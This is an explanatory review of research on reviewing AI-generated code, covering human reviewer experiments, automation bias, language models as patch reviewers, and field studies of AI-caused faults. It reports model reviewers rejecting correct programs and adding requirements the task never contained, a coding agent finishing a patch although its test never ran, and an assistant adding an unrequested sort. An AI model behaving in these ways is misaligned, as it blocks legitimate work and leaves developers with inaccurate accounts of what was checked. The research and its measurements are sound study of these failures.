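A warning after the review helped some participants, so the next step was to tell reviewers beforehand what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. They told everyone to assume the code compiled and passed all its tests. The code had two weaknesses. It could write a user's password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

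| Instructions | Noticed the password in the log | Noticed MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 7 relevant items | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(Both papers misprint one percentage, so the figures in these two tables come from the counts.)

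Telling reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, and the checklists had no statistically significant additional effect. Reviewers without this instruction often said they had been looking at other things, such as the code's structure or readability. One participant who missed the use of MD5 had expected the method to be configurable elsewhere in the software. Reviewers could easily make the same assumption about a missing check.

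People who write code also respond to security reminders, which helped some of the coding agents in the previous section. Braz and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the 20 whose task didn't mention security stored the passwords safely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution added some protection.

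Both weaknesses in the 2022 experiment were visible in the code, so the experiment does not show whether checklists help reviewers find omissions. Checklists might help more with omissions, because an item such as "Can this payment go out twice?" gives the reviewer a requirement that can't be seen in the code. But somebody has to think of that item first, and a general security checklist would not contain it.

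Information about the rest of the program may also help reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 practitioners and students used a tool that analyses which other code a change affects. They reviewed faster and found more bugs. By contrast, in an experiment with 183 students, turning review into a game had no effect on its quality.

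### Spinellis's argument about generated code

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. He draws on cognitive psychology and on how language models work, but the psychological studies he relies on did not test code reviewers.

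Spinellis first argues that a programmer who tries to change unfamiliar code without understanding it will probably fail, so the work itself tests their understanding. A reviewer whose AI-written change has already passed the automated tests lacks this check, and can approve code in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Spinellis presents this as a fact about how programmers work and cites no experiment. Someone reviewing a colleague's code can make the same mistake, but the colleague usually had to understand the change to write it, whereas possibly nobody has understood a generated change.

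Practitioners similarly complain that AI-written code often arrives with no design rationale and nobody to ask about it, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from their public comments. The reviewer must then reconstruct the intent instead of checking the code against it. These comments are opinions rather than measurements, but they describe a disadvantage that the code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment did not have, since they were given a specification to check the code against.

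Without an outside test, reviewers have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites two findings that people do this badly. The first is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill tend to overrate their performance because judging it takes the same skill. He infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty generated code, though Kruger and Dunning's original experiments tested university students on humour, logic and grammar. The second is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. The original study asked students about devices such as sewing machines, can openers and photocopiers, and Spinellis says only that the illusion could well apply to code.

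In an older experiment by Basili and Selby, the 32 professional programmers believed, on average, that they had found 75% of a program's faults, when they had found 50%. However, their estimates after code reading correlated closely with their actual results (0.79, where 1 is perfect), while their estimates after functional testing showed no correlation. Code readers could evidently tell a good session from a bad one, so they judged their own work better than we would expect from Spinellis's argument.

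According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), an early experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The assistant is long out of date, and the participants were writing code, not reviewing a finished change.

Spinellis also argues that a reviewer can often catch a colleague's mistake by thinking about the problem differently, but that a language model's faulty code still looks right because the model produces probable text. He offers no experiment for this either, although the practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also say that polished code is harder to review. The idea seems particularly relevant to omissions, because leaving out a check makes a program shorter and easier to read. Testing it would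 require two versions of the same faulty code, one polished and one untidy.

The closest experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), varied complexity instead. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions. Reviewers can therefore accept incorrect code when it is complex as well as when it looks clean.

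The last part of the argument is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from aviation, the monitoring of automated tasks and medical diagnosis. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. None of this evidence comes from code review, but the finding about effort may apply there, because correcting an omission usually takes more effort than approving the change.

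Research on automation bias uses "omission" in a different sense, to mean a person's failure to notice a problem that the automated system did not address. Spinellis gives a missing handler or test as an example in code. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because much of the research concerns systems designed to warn people of problems, while a coding agent's job is to write code.

### How reviewers respond to an AI label

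Experiments that label who or what wrote the code have found little sign that programmers review code less carefully when they learn that a model wrote it, and some have found the opposite. Strong automation bias might be expected to make them less careful.

Rahman and colleagues summarise three experiments on whether people treat code differently when told that a machine wrote it. In an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study of 37 students, Huang and colleagues found that participants accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author (supposedly an automated repair tool, not a language model). Tang and colleagues had 28 students repair code and told some of them that it came from a language model. Those students put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. Singh and colleagues, with many more participants, found no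 statistically supported effect of an AI label on whether developers accepted a revision.

Reviewers may also invent reasons for their suspicion. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants admitted a bias about "computer generated" code and justified it by saying the code was too complex and hard to understand, although people had written all of it.

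In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to measure how 32 practitioners read code labelled as AI-generated. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines. Humans wrote all the code, but in two of the files a label attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

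Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages. But the researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps between points where the eyes rested, and this did not change. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but they had only spent more time on it.

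It is unknown whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the faults in the files the participants found. They planted the faults, which included wrong variables and function calls, to make the task realistic. The files came without tests.

The prompts in the labels may help reviewers catch omissions more than the labels themselves do. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they had used the prompt, and seven of those treated it at least partly as a list of requirements. Those seven looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the tool had done what was asked. Like comparing code with a specification, this could reveal a missing feature if the prompt mentions it.

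Surveys also suggest distrust of AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI ones less. The share who said they would block a change while they still had doubts rose from 19.4% for human authors to 43.9% for AI. These are self-reports, which the eye-tracking experiment shows can differ from behaviour.

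A label in a one-hour experiment may not reproduce the conditions in which automation bias develops. People may start out suspicious and become less careful after months in which most of the generated code worked. They may also ignore some of it. *An Eye for AI*, another eye-tracking study, recorded 35 professional and student developers as they programmed with AI suggestions, and found that the developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. This doesn't show that unread code entered their programs, because they may not have accepted the suggestions they ignored.

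No experiment described here tests omissions in generated code separately from other errors. A direct test would give reviewers the same AI-written change in two versions, one with an incorrect line and one with a necessary line missing, and compare how often they noticed each fault. Giving only half of the reviewers the original request would also show how much seeing it helps. For now, the evidence that people overlook omissions in generated code comes mainly from studies of human-written code.

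### Whether review is for finding bugs

The low detection rates may matter less if review has a purpose other than catching bugs. In *What Is Code Review For?*, a programmer who writes as Glyph says that "Code review is not for catching bugs." He argues that people get tired and miss faults that they aren't looking for or that keep recurring. He also cites evidence that they can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. He concludes that a team needs tests or other automatic checks to catch a type of error reliably.

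Glyph sees three better uses for review. A reviewer who keeps noticing the same kind of bug can prompt the team to build an automatic check for it. Reviews also introduce newcomers to a project's tools and habits, and let them question those habits. The last two uses depend on a colleague who learns, and Glyph argues that a language model can't learn from review comments the way a person can. He therefore advises teams to turn each mistake they notice in generated code into an automatic check.

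*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, by Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, gives the more usual view that review is mainly intended to find defects and quality problems. In practice, what reviewers achieve is closer to Glyph's account. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that most of the problems fixed during review concern evolvability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later.

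The experiments support Glyph on reliability. Reviewers missed many faults even though every program and change was shorter than 400 lines, so keeping changes short is not enough. The rise from 3% to 46% when Braz and colleagues mentioned security also fits Glyph's point that people miss what they are not looking for.

But human reviewers are still useful for finding bugs. In the experiment by Basili and Selby, the professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, compared with 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Today's testing tools are much better than those of 1984, so the ranking might now be different. Even so, a method that finds half the faults is worth using alongside others, though it is unsafe as the only check.

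Glyph's remedy is also harder to apply to omissions, because an automatic check covers only requirements that somebody has thought of. A reviewer who compares the code with the original request may be the first to notice that the code omits a requirement.

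## Experiments with language models as code reviewers

Comparing a patch with the original request helps human reviewers find omissions, and a language model can do this in seconds. But it can also accept a defective patch or reject a good one. The catch rate is the share of defective patches that a reviewer rejects, and over-rejection is the share of acceptable patches that it rejects. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because one that rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

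### Finding deleted lines

The simplest way to test whether a model notices an omission is to show it the text before and after a deletion. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, and asked 14 models to list the missing lines. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of listed lines that were missing with the share of missing lines that the model listed. On pull requests, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.0 out of 100, compared with 96.0 on number sequences.

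When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2 on pull requests. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and would stand out in code. A more informative experiment put the words "missing line" at each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests from 35.7 to 64.9 without extended reasoning. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links tokens to other relevant tokens, has nothing to link to where text is absent. The improvement fits that explanation, but part of it comes from the placeholders showing the model where to look.

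These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. An ordinary file-comparison program could also solve the task perfectly. Reviewing a new patch is harder, because there is no complete version to compare it with.

### Patches that leave something out

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this harder task using 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues in ten open-source Python projects. Official tests hidden from the agent showed that 101 of the resulting patches were defective. Of these, 76 omitted required behaviour, 9 broke something that had worked before, and 16 contained no code change. Omissions made up 89% of the 85 defective patches that changed any code.

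One issue asked the developers of Django to make a database filter called `isnull` reject any value other than True or False. The agent added a check like this one, where `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError("The value must be True or False.")
```

Python treats 1 and True as equal, so the integer 1 passes the check that the value is in `(True, False)`. Testing the value's type with `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)` would have rejected it. The agent had written a test that supplied the value 1 and checked for an error, which would have exposed the omission. The test never ran, because the testing tool found no tests and the agent finished anyway.

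Six models reviewed the patches. All were smaller or older than GPT-5.4, because the researchers wanted to know when a weaker model can check a stronger one. A reviewer could accept, reject or answer "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided the verdict. The researchers then varied the information each reviewer received.

When given only the issue and the patch, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted the Django patch in all five votes. It also accepted all nine omissions in a development set of 32 patches. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the bad patches in that set, but it rejected almost no good ones.

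Giving reviewers the full trace, a record of what the agent read, wrote and ran, helped little. The verdict on the Django patch was "uncertain" with the trace, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B caught only 17% of omissions. Even with a long trace, the reviewer still has to work out what the agent failed to do.

The researchers also tried organised notes compiled by software. The notes matched parts of the patch to the requirements and listed possible risks, but nobody had checked whether the risks were real. The notes for the Django patch included the warning that the comparison "can be surprising for 0/1", and Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected the patch in all five votes. But with such notes, it also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches.

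Finally, the reviewers saw the results of the official tests. The table compares these results with the unchecked notes on 122 patches (90 defective and 32 acceptable) that the researchers had held back from development.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, notes | Over-rejection, notes | Catch rate, official tests | Over-rejection, official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
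| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the notes, the reviewers rejected good patches almost as often as bad ones. Each reviewer's two rejection rates were within ten percentage points of each other, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected good patches slightly more often than bad ones. Larger models were not consistently better.

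### Why the official results are an upper limit

The official tests determined which patches counted as defective, so GPT-4.1, which saw their results, only had to repeat the answer to get a perfect score. Programmers usually can't review patches this way, because developers tend to write these tests together with the correct fix, and so the tests don't exist yet when a patch arrives. The score shows how well a weak reviewer could do if somebody had already built a decisive check.

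Even when given the test results, some models misread them. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches, although the evidence showed that they had passed. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment and examined 198 false rejections. In 173 of them, the model wrote that the official tests had failed while quoting a line that showed a pass. They recommend that software act on a decisive test result instead of having a small model interpret it.

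In another experiment, the researchers removed one necessary branch from each of 15 correct patches, so that the code still ran but did less. With the usual notes, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions and Llama 3.1 8B caught 7%. When the notes also named the missing piece, both models caught all 15. This suggests that models, like the human reviewers in the previous section, have more trouble thinking of a requirement than checking it. Naming the missing piece is not a remedy, though, because somebody has to know what it is first.

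### Tests that must fail before the change

To check the code without the official tests, Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test for each patch, based on the issue and the patch. They first ran each test on the unpatched project and kept it only if it failed because the requested behaviour was missing. They discarded tests that passed or that failed for an unrelated reason, such as a setup error.

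Suppose an agent has to add the duplicate check to the refund program. A test with a single refund of 10.00 passes before and after the change, so it can't show whether the check works, and the rule discards it. A test that lists the same refund twice and checks for a single payment fails on the old program. If it still fails after the change, the patch has not added a working duplicate check.

The full procedure has four steps:

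1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if static analysis finds an error that the patch caused.
3. If there is a usable generated test, reject the patch if it fails and accept it if it passes.
4. Otherwise, ask Llama 3.1 8B, which may answer "uncertain".

On 121 held-out patches from GPT-5.4, this procedure had a catch rate of 76% and an over-rejection rate of 66%. On 59 patches from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 80% and 67%. It therefore separated good patches from bad ones only slightly better than the unchecked notes did, and it would block about two thirds of acceptable patches. The first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 cases, and most of the false rejections (19 of 21) came from Llama 3.1 8B in the last step.

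The generated tests were more informative when a patch failed them. Of the patches the procedure rejected for failing a generated test, 82% were defective, but only 30% of those it accepted for passing one were correct. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can justify rejecting a patch, but a single pass cannot establish that the patch is correct. In one Django task, a defective patch passed because the generated test checked only part of the required behaviour. Failures can also mislead, as when another generated test required more than the issue asked for and even the developers' own fix failed it.

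Both percentages depend on how many of the patches were correct. About 70% of the held-out patches that changed any code were defective, so failing a test raised the chance of a defect only from about 70% to 82%, and passing one left the chance of correctness near 30%. If an agent usually wrote correct patches, a patch that passed would be less likely to be defective. The figures come from at most 22 patches.

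Guo and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 read files, search the project and run code before deciding. It was tested on 40 of the held-out patches. It reached a decision on 55% of them and was wrong in 36% of those decisions, compared with 46% for the four-step procedure on the same patches. But it issued less than one command per patch on average, so this was a weak test of what a more active reviewer could find.

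### Rejecting correct code

Over-rejection also occurs with short programs and clear descriptions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. They asked five models whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both, plus corrected code if the answer was no. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, one of the study's three benchmarks.

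| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when it also had to propose a fix than when it only had to answer yes or no. GPT-4o's rejections of correct programs nearly tripled, while the share of faulty programs it accepted fell only slightly, from 2.4% to zero.

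Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the stated reason was that the code's logic was wrong, often with no input to prove it. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that the task did not contain. Models can thus make unsupported additions when reviewing code as well as when writing it. If a coding agent follows such a review, the invented requirement may end up in the program.

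The models were better at explaining real omissions. When they correctly rejected a program with missing logic, 81% of their explanations identified that type of fault, the highest share for any type. These tasks resemble Basili and Selby's experiment, in which people reading short programs with a full specification found omissions about as often as other faults.

Some of the false rejections may be reasonable, because a vague description can have several valid readings and the benchmark accepts only one. Most of the models are also old, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, still rejected more than a third of the correct HumanEval programs when it had to propose a fix.

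Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running each proposed fix alongside the original program. If both versions pass the tests and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and their filter overturns the rejection. Across the five models, the average rate of false rejection on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, but most models accepted slightly more faulty programs. The filter relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, so these results, like the official results in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, reflect how models perform when good tests already exist.

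### Reviewing real pull requests

A code review often takes several rounds, in which the author revises the code and the reviewer checks whether each problem is gone. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCR-Bench, a benchmark built from 2,269 such reviews on GitHub. Seven models had to find the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or back again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an F1 score of 55 out of 100. About 58% of the defects it reported matched known ones, and it found 63% of the known defects.

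The models were best at finding missing or inadequate checks, with an average success rate of 56%, compared with 39% for problems in how the code was organised. The models in MCR-Bench could read the earlier discussion, where a human reviewer might already have pointed out the missing check, which may explain the apparent conflict with Guo and colleagues' results on omissions.

Long reviews caused further errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score fell from 65 in the second round to 48 in the seventh, though GPT-5.2's fluctuated without a steady decline. In 25% of the missed defects, the model had stopped mentioning a problem that the author had not yet fixed. In another 15%, it treated a partial fix as complete. A reviewer might make the same mistake with the repair in the first section, which corrected the handling of null in only one of two places. In 33% of the false alarms, the model again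 reported a defect that the author had already fixed.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested four review tools that programmers already use. The researchers turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automatic tests. Each tool reviewed the same pull requests, and a coding agent revised the code according to the tool's comments. The tests then checked whether the revision resolved the human reviewer's concern. Most of the researchers work at universities, but one works at SonarSource, which sells code-analysis software.

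| Tool | Comments per pull request | Human concerns resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | – | 41.5% |

Human reviewers score 100% on this benchmark because it includes only human comments that had already led the coding agent to a successful revision. The results therefore don't show that people find more problems than the tools do. If the tests came from the tools' comments instead, people might score badly. Two annotators judged 84% of a sample of 92 tool comments useful, so the tools mostly raised different concerns from the human reviewers.

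The tests can also be too strict. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the text or structure of the code instead of running it, and these can fail a reasonable alternative solution. In one case, Claude Code correctly warned that a 200-character limit was too short and suggested a higher one, but the test required a field type with no length limit.

Qodo, the company behind PR-Agent, has its own benchmark, in which a language model judges the reviews. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers and reports that benchmarks that test a review by running code are still uncommon.

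### Monperrus's case for replacing human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents are now good enough to replace mandatory human review for most changes. In his view, agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team more cheaply than people can. He considers having people review agents' code a dead end. Agents write faster than people can read, so the queue grows, and tired reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests. He proposes that an independent agent review each change, with a person stepping in when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

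His paper synthesises earlier work and reports no new experiments. The experiments on human reviewers partly support him, since only 21% of participants in one noticed an unchecked number. But his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code relies on a 2015 paper about code review at Microsoft, written before coding agents existed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that agent-written pull requests on GitHub receive less review and merge several times faster. This fits his account, but the paper also warns that such trends are unstable. The experiments in the previous section that labelled code as AI-written found little sign that people review such code less carefully.

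The results for model reviewers are harder to reconcile with his proposal. He describes agent reviews as deterministic, yet changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval from 26% to 73%. An automatic gate that rejected 66% of acceptable patches would also create its own queue, because somebody would have to sort the false alarms from the real defects.

Monperrus expects that some agents will approve defective code without warning, and suggests requiring several of them to agree before a change goes through. This would catch more defects but also block more good work. Suppose two reviewers each match GPT-4.1 with unchecked notes, which caught 69% of defective patches and rejected 62% of correct ones, and make their mistakes independently. If either can block a patch, together they would catch 90% of defective patches and reject 86% of correct ones. The catch rate would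 rise less if they tended to miss the same defects. Monperrus also wants agents to admit uncertainty, but people then have to review those cases. In another part of the experiment by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with unchecked notes answered "uncertain" on 40 of 61 correct patches.

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, and Guo and colleagues deliberately chose weak reviewers, so better models may narrow the gap. The experiments also never gave people and models the same defective patches under equal conditions, which a fair test of his claim would require. His proposal is most convincing where the agent runs tests as well as reading the code, because reliable test results improved reviews far more than a larger model did.

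Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Many omissions involve such requirements. In an earlier experiment, for example, all six agents missed an unstated rule about which server files a program may read. An agent that does not know about a requirement has no reason to report uncertainty, so it may never pass the change to a person. The reviewer agents in the experiment by Bai and colleagues approved insecure code for much the same reason.

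## Studies of code in real projects and surveys of developers

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the tasks and knew the right answers, but in studies of real projects they do neither. Nobody has a full list of the faults in a working program, so researchers count visible signs of trouble, such as bug fixes, warnings from analysis tools or reverted changes. The results depend heavily on which signs they count, and a missing check for duplicates may produce none of them.

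### Faults that developers blamed on AI

Tufano and colleagues built their catalogue of 87 problem types from three sources. They first searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits (saved changes to a project) in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search returned 914 commits, and the researchers read every one they could still open. They rejected 485 as false matches, such as fixes for problems that an AI reviewer had found in human-written code. Another 131 were no longer available and 68 were duplicates, which left 230 confirmed fixes.

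The second source was ChatGPT conversations that programmers had shared through links on GitHub. The team kept 299 that contained code and a sign of an admitted mistake, such as "You're right!". These conversations had 1,863 exchanges, each a message and its reply, and 453 of those exchanges showed a fault in the generated code. Finally, the team interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers. The commits supplied 51 of the problem types, the conversations added 25, and the interviews added 11.

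The table shows how often five kinds of problem appeared. An edge case is an unusual but possible input, such as an empty list.

| Problem | Commits | Exchanges | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent function or attribute | 15 | 47 | 6 | 68 |
| Missing edge case | 13 | 25 | 6 | 44 |
| Incomplete feature or accidental deletion | 10 | 29 | 10 | 49 |
| Inadequate error handling or defensive checks | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
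| Wrong algorithm or strategy | 7 | 54 | 10 | 71 |

(The paper's text gives 69 nonexistent functions and 50 incomplete features, one more than its own breakdown in each case.)

The middle three rows are all omissions. Together they appear 35 times in commits, compared with 15 for nonexistent functions. In conversations the counts are much closer, at 55 and 47. This fits Willison's argument that invented names usually cause an error early on. Programmers seem to fix many of them during the conversation, while more of the omissions get into the project. But the numbers are small, and a single commit can count under several problems.

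### A false checksum, an unrequested sort and deleted methods

One of the commits repaired a script that downloads OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The script calculates a checksum, a string that depends on the exact contents of the downloaded file, and compares it with a stored value. Copilot had correctly updated the version from 3.5.1 to 3.5.2, but it had also replaced the stored checksum with an invented one, so the script would have rejected the correct file after downloading it.

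Like the birthdays in the theory section, a checksum is a value that a model can't infer from other examples. It has to have seen the checksum or calculate it from the file. Here the invented checksum caused a visible error because the script was written to compare it with the file's actual checksum. If an agent had removed that comparison to get rid of the error, the script would have stopped checking the file without any warning.

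In another project, which handles polls, a developer removed a sort that Copilot had added without being asked. The commit message reads: "Was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason." Like the rounding in the refund program, the sort runs without an error. The developer may have noticed it only because the order of the options is easy to see. A similar addition to a calculation that nobody looks at could remain for much longer.

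The catalogue has no total for unrequested behaviour. Tufano and colleagues classify the sort as an algorithmic error, and they group unneeded code with duplicated code in a single category of 26 instances. Some of the duplicates came from models rewriting a component the project already had.

The third example, an omission, comes from a conversation about an F# program. The developer asked ChatGPT to add a method called `Yield` that would set every value to a reasonable default, and the model did so. The developer then asked it to extend the program to more types of data, and replied to the new version, "You left out all the Yield methods."

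In this case, the developer had stated the requirement and the model had already met it, whereas most omissions in the security benchmarks involved rules that the specification did not state. Rerunning a test written for the first request would have caught the deletion, but testing only the new data types might have missed it.

Tufano and colleagues identified a cause for some of the faults, attributing 116 to the model and 70 to the request. Those attributed to the model included 28 where it lost track of a long conversation, 27 where it invented part of a library and 24 where it ignored instructions. Of those attributed to the request, 43 came from incomplete requirements, the most common cause they give figures for. A programmer who adds the missing requirement may therefore prevent some omissions without changing the model.

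### Why wrong algorithms rarely appear in commits

Wrong algorithms account for about 12% of faulty exchanges in the conversations (54 cases) and about 3% of confirmed fixes in the commits (seven cases). Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong, because they try the draft, see that it fails and ask for another.

The gap may also be wider because the researchers count exchanges. An error that persists across several exchanges can count several times, whereas a commit usually records a repair once. In one conversation, a developer wanted a program to restore the stress marks in words. ChatGPT's code treated the mark as punctuation and split the word in two. The model then kept adjusting the spacing and word matching without correcting that mistake.

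Inadequate error handling has the opposite pattern, with 12 commits and one exchange. A program that lacks it can work when its author tries it on a good file. The fault appears later, when a file is missing or a service fails, and by then the code is in the project. Thirteen cases are too few to prove this explanation, but they are consistent with the difference between loud and silent faults.

Some faults that get into a project come from using a real name in the wrong place. In one commit, a developer admitted to "poor review skills" after Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needed `selectChunks()`. Both functions exist, so checking that the name was defined would not have revealed the mistake.

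### Faults that nobody noticed

A fault enters the commit data only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI tool and says so in a public commit message that matches the researchers' search terms. Suppose 100 invented functions and 100 missing checks get into a set of projects. Developers notice 90 of the functions and 20 of the checks, and write a matching message for one in ten of the faults they notice of each kind. The researchers would find nine invented functions and two missing checks, although the two faults were equally common.

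The conversations have the same limitation, because a fault counted only if the user pointed it out or the model apologised for it. If omissions are harder to notice than invented names, the true ratio of omissions to invented names is higher than the 35 to 15 found in the commits. The counts also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how much generated code the same developers used without complaint.

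Tufano and colleagues had studied only conversations that contained an apology and had no more than 19 exchanges. To test these two filters, they read some of the conversations they had excluded. Of 30 longer conversations with an apology, 21 had relevant faults, 128 in total, but none of a new type. They found faults in only two of 30 shorter conversations without an apology. The catalogue therefore seems fairly complete for the types of fault people notice. The count for each type is less certain, because two researchers who both found a fault in a commit gave it exactly the same labels only 40% of the time before they settled their differences.

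### Three measurements that seem to disagree

Other researchers compare AI-assisted code with human code, or compare the same developers before and after they start using AI. They measure different things, so their results appear to conflict.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) gives the least favourable figures for AI-assisted code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects and counted 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human one. Gaps in error handling, including missing null checks, were nearly twice as common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common. Many of the issues would not make a program fail, because the total includes problems with readability, formatting and naming.

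CodeRabbit could not confirm who had written the code, so it looked for signs of AI involvement. It found them in 320 pull requests and assumed that people had written the other 150. Any AI code in the human group would probably make the two groups look more alike than they are. More importantly, the figures are per pull request, and a longer change gives a reviewer more code to find problems in.

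*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Afterwards, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored changed about 56% more lines than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were also 56% larger, their 68% excess of issues per pull request would shrink to about 8% per line. This is only a rough estimate, because the projects differ.

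The company met its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and they estimate that adopting and using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, so the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

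*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It identified adopters by the configuration files that guide the agent. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this increase was gone after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

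Much of that increase came from the projects having more code. In a second statistical model that accounted for project size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%, which suggests that the code itself had also become more complicated. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so the results apply to much older models than today's.

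The table shows what each measurement would probably reveal about the duplicate check missing from the refund program.

| Study | What it measures | Result | Would it reveal the missing check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Issues per pull request | 10.83 with AI, 6.45 without | Only if the reviewer thought of it |
| He and colleagues, company | Share of pull requests that undo an earlier one | Slightly lower | Only if somebody noticed and undid the whole change |
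| He and colleagues, Cursor | Warnings and complexity | Up 30% and 42% | Probably not |

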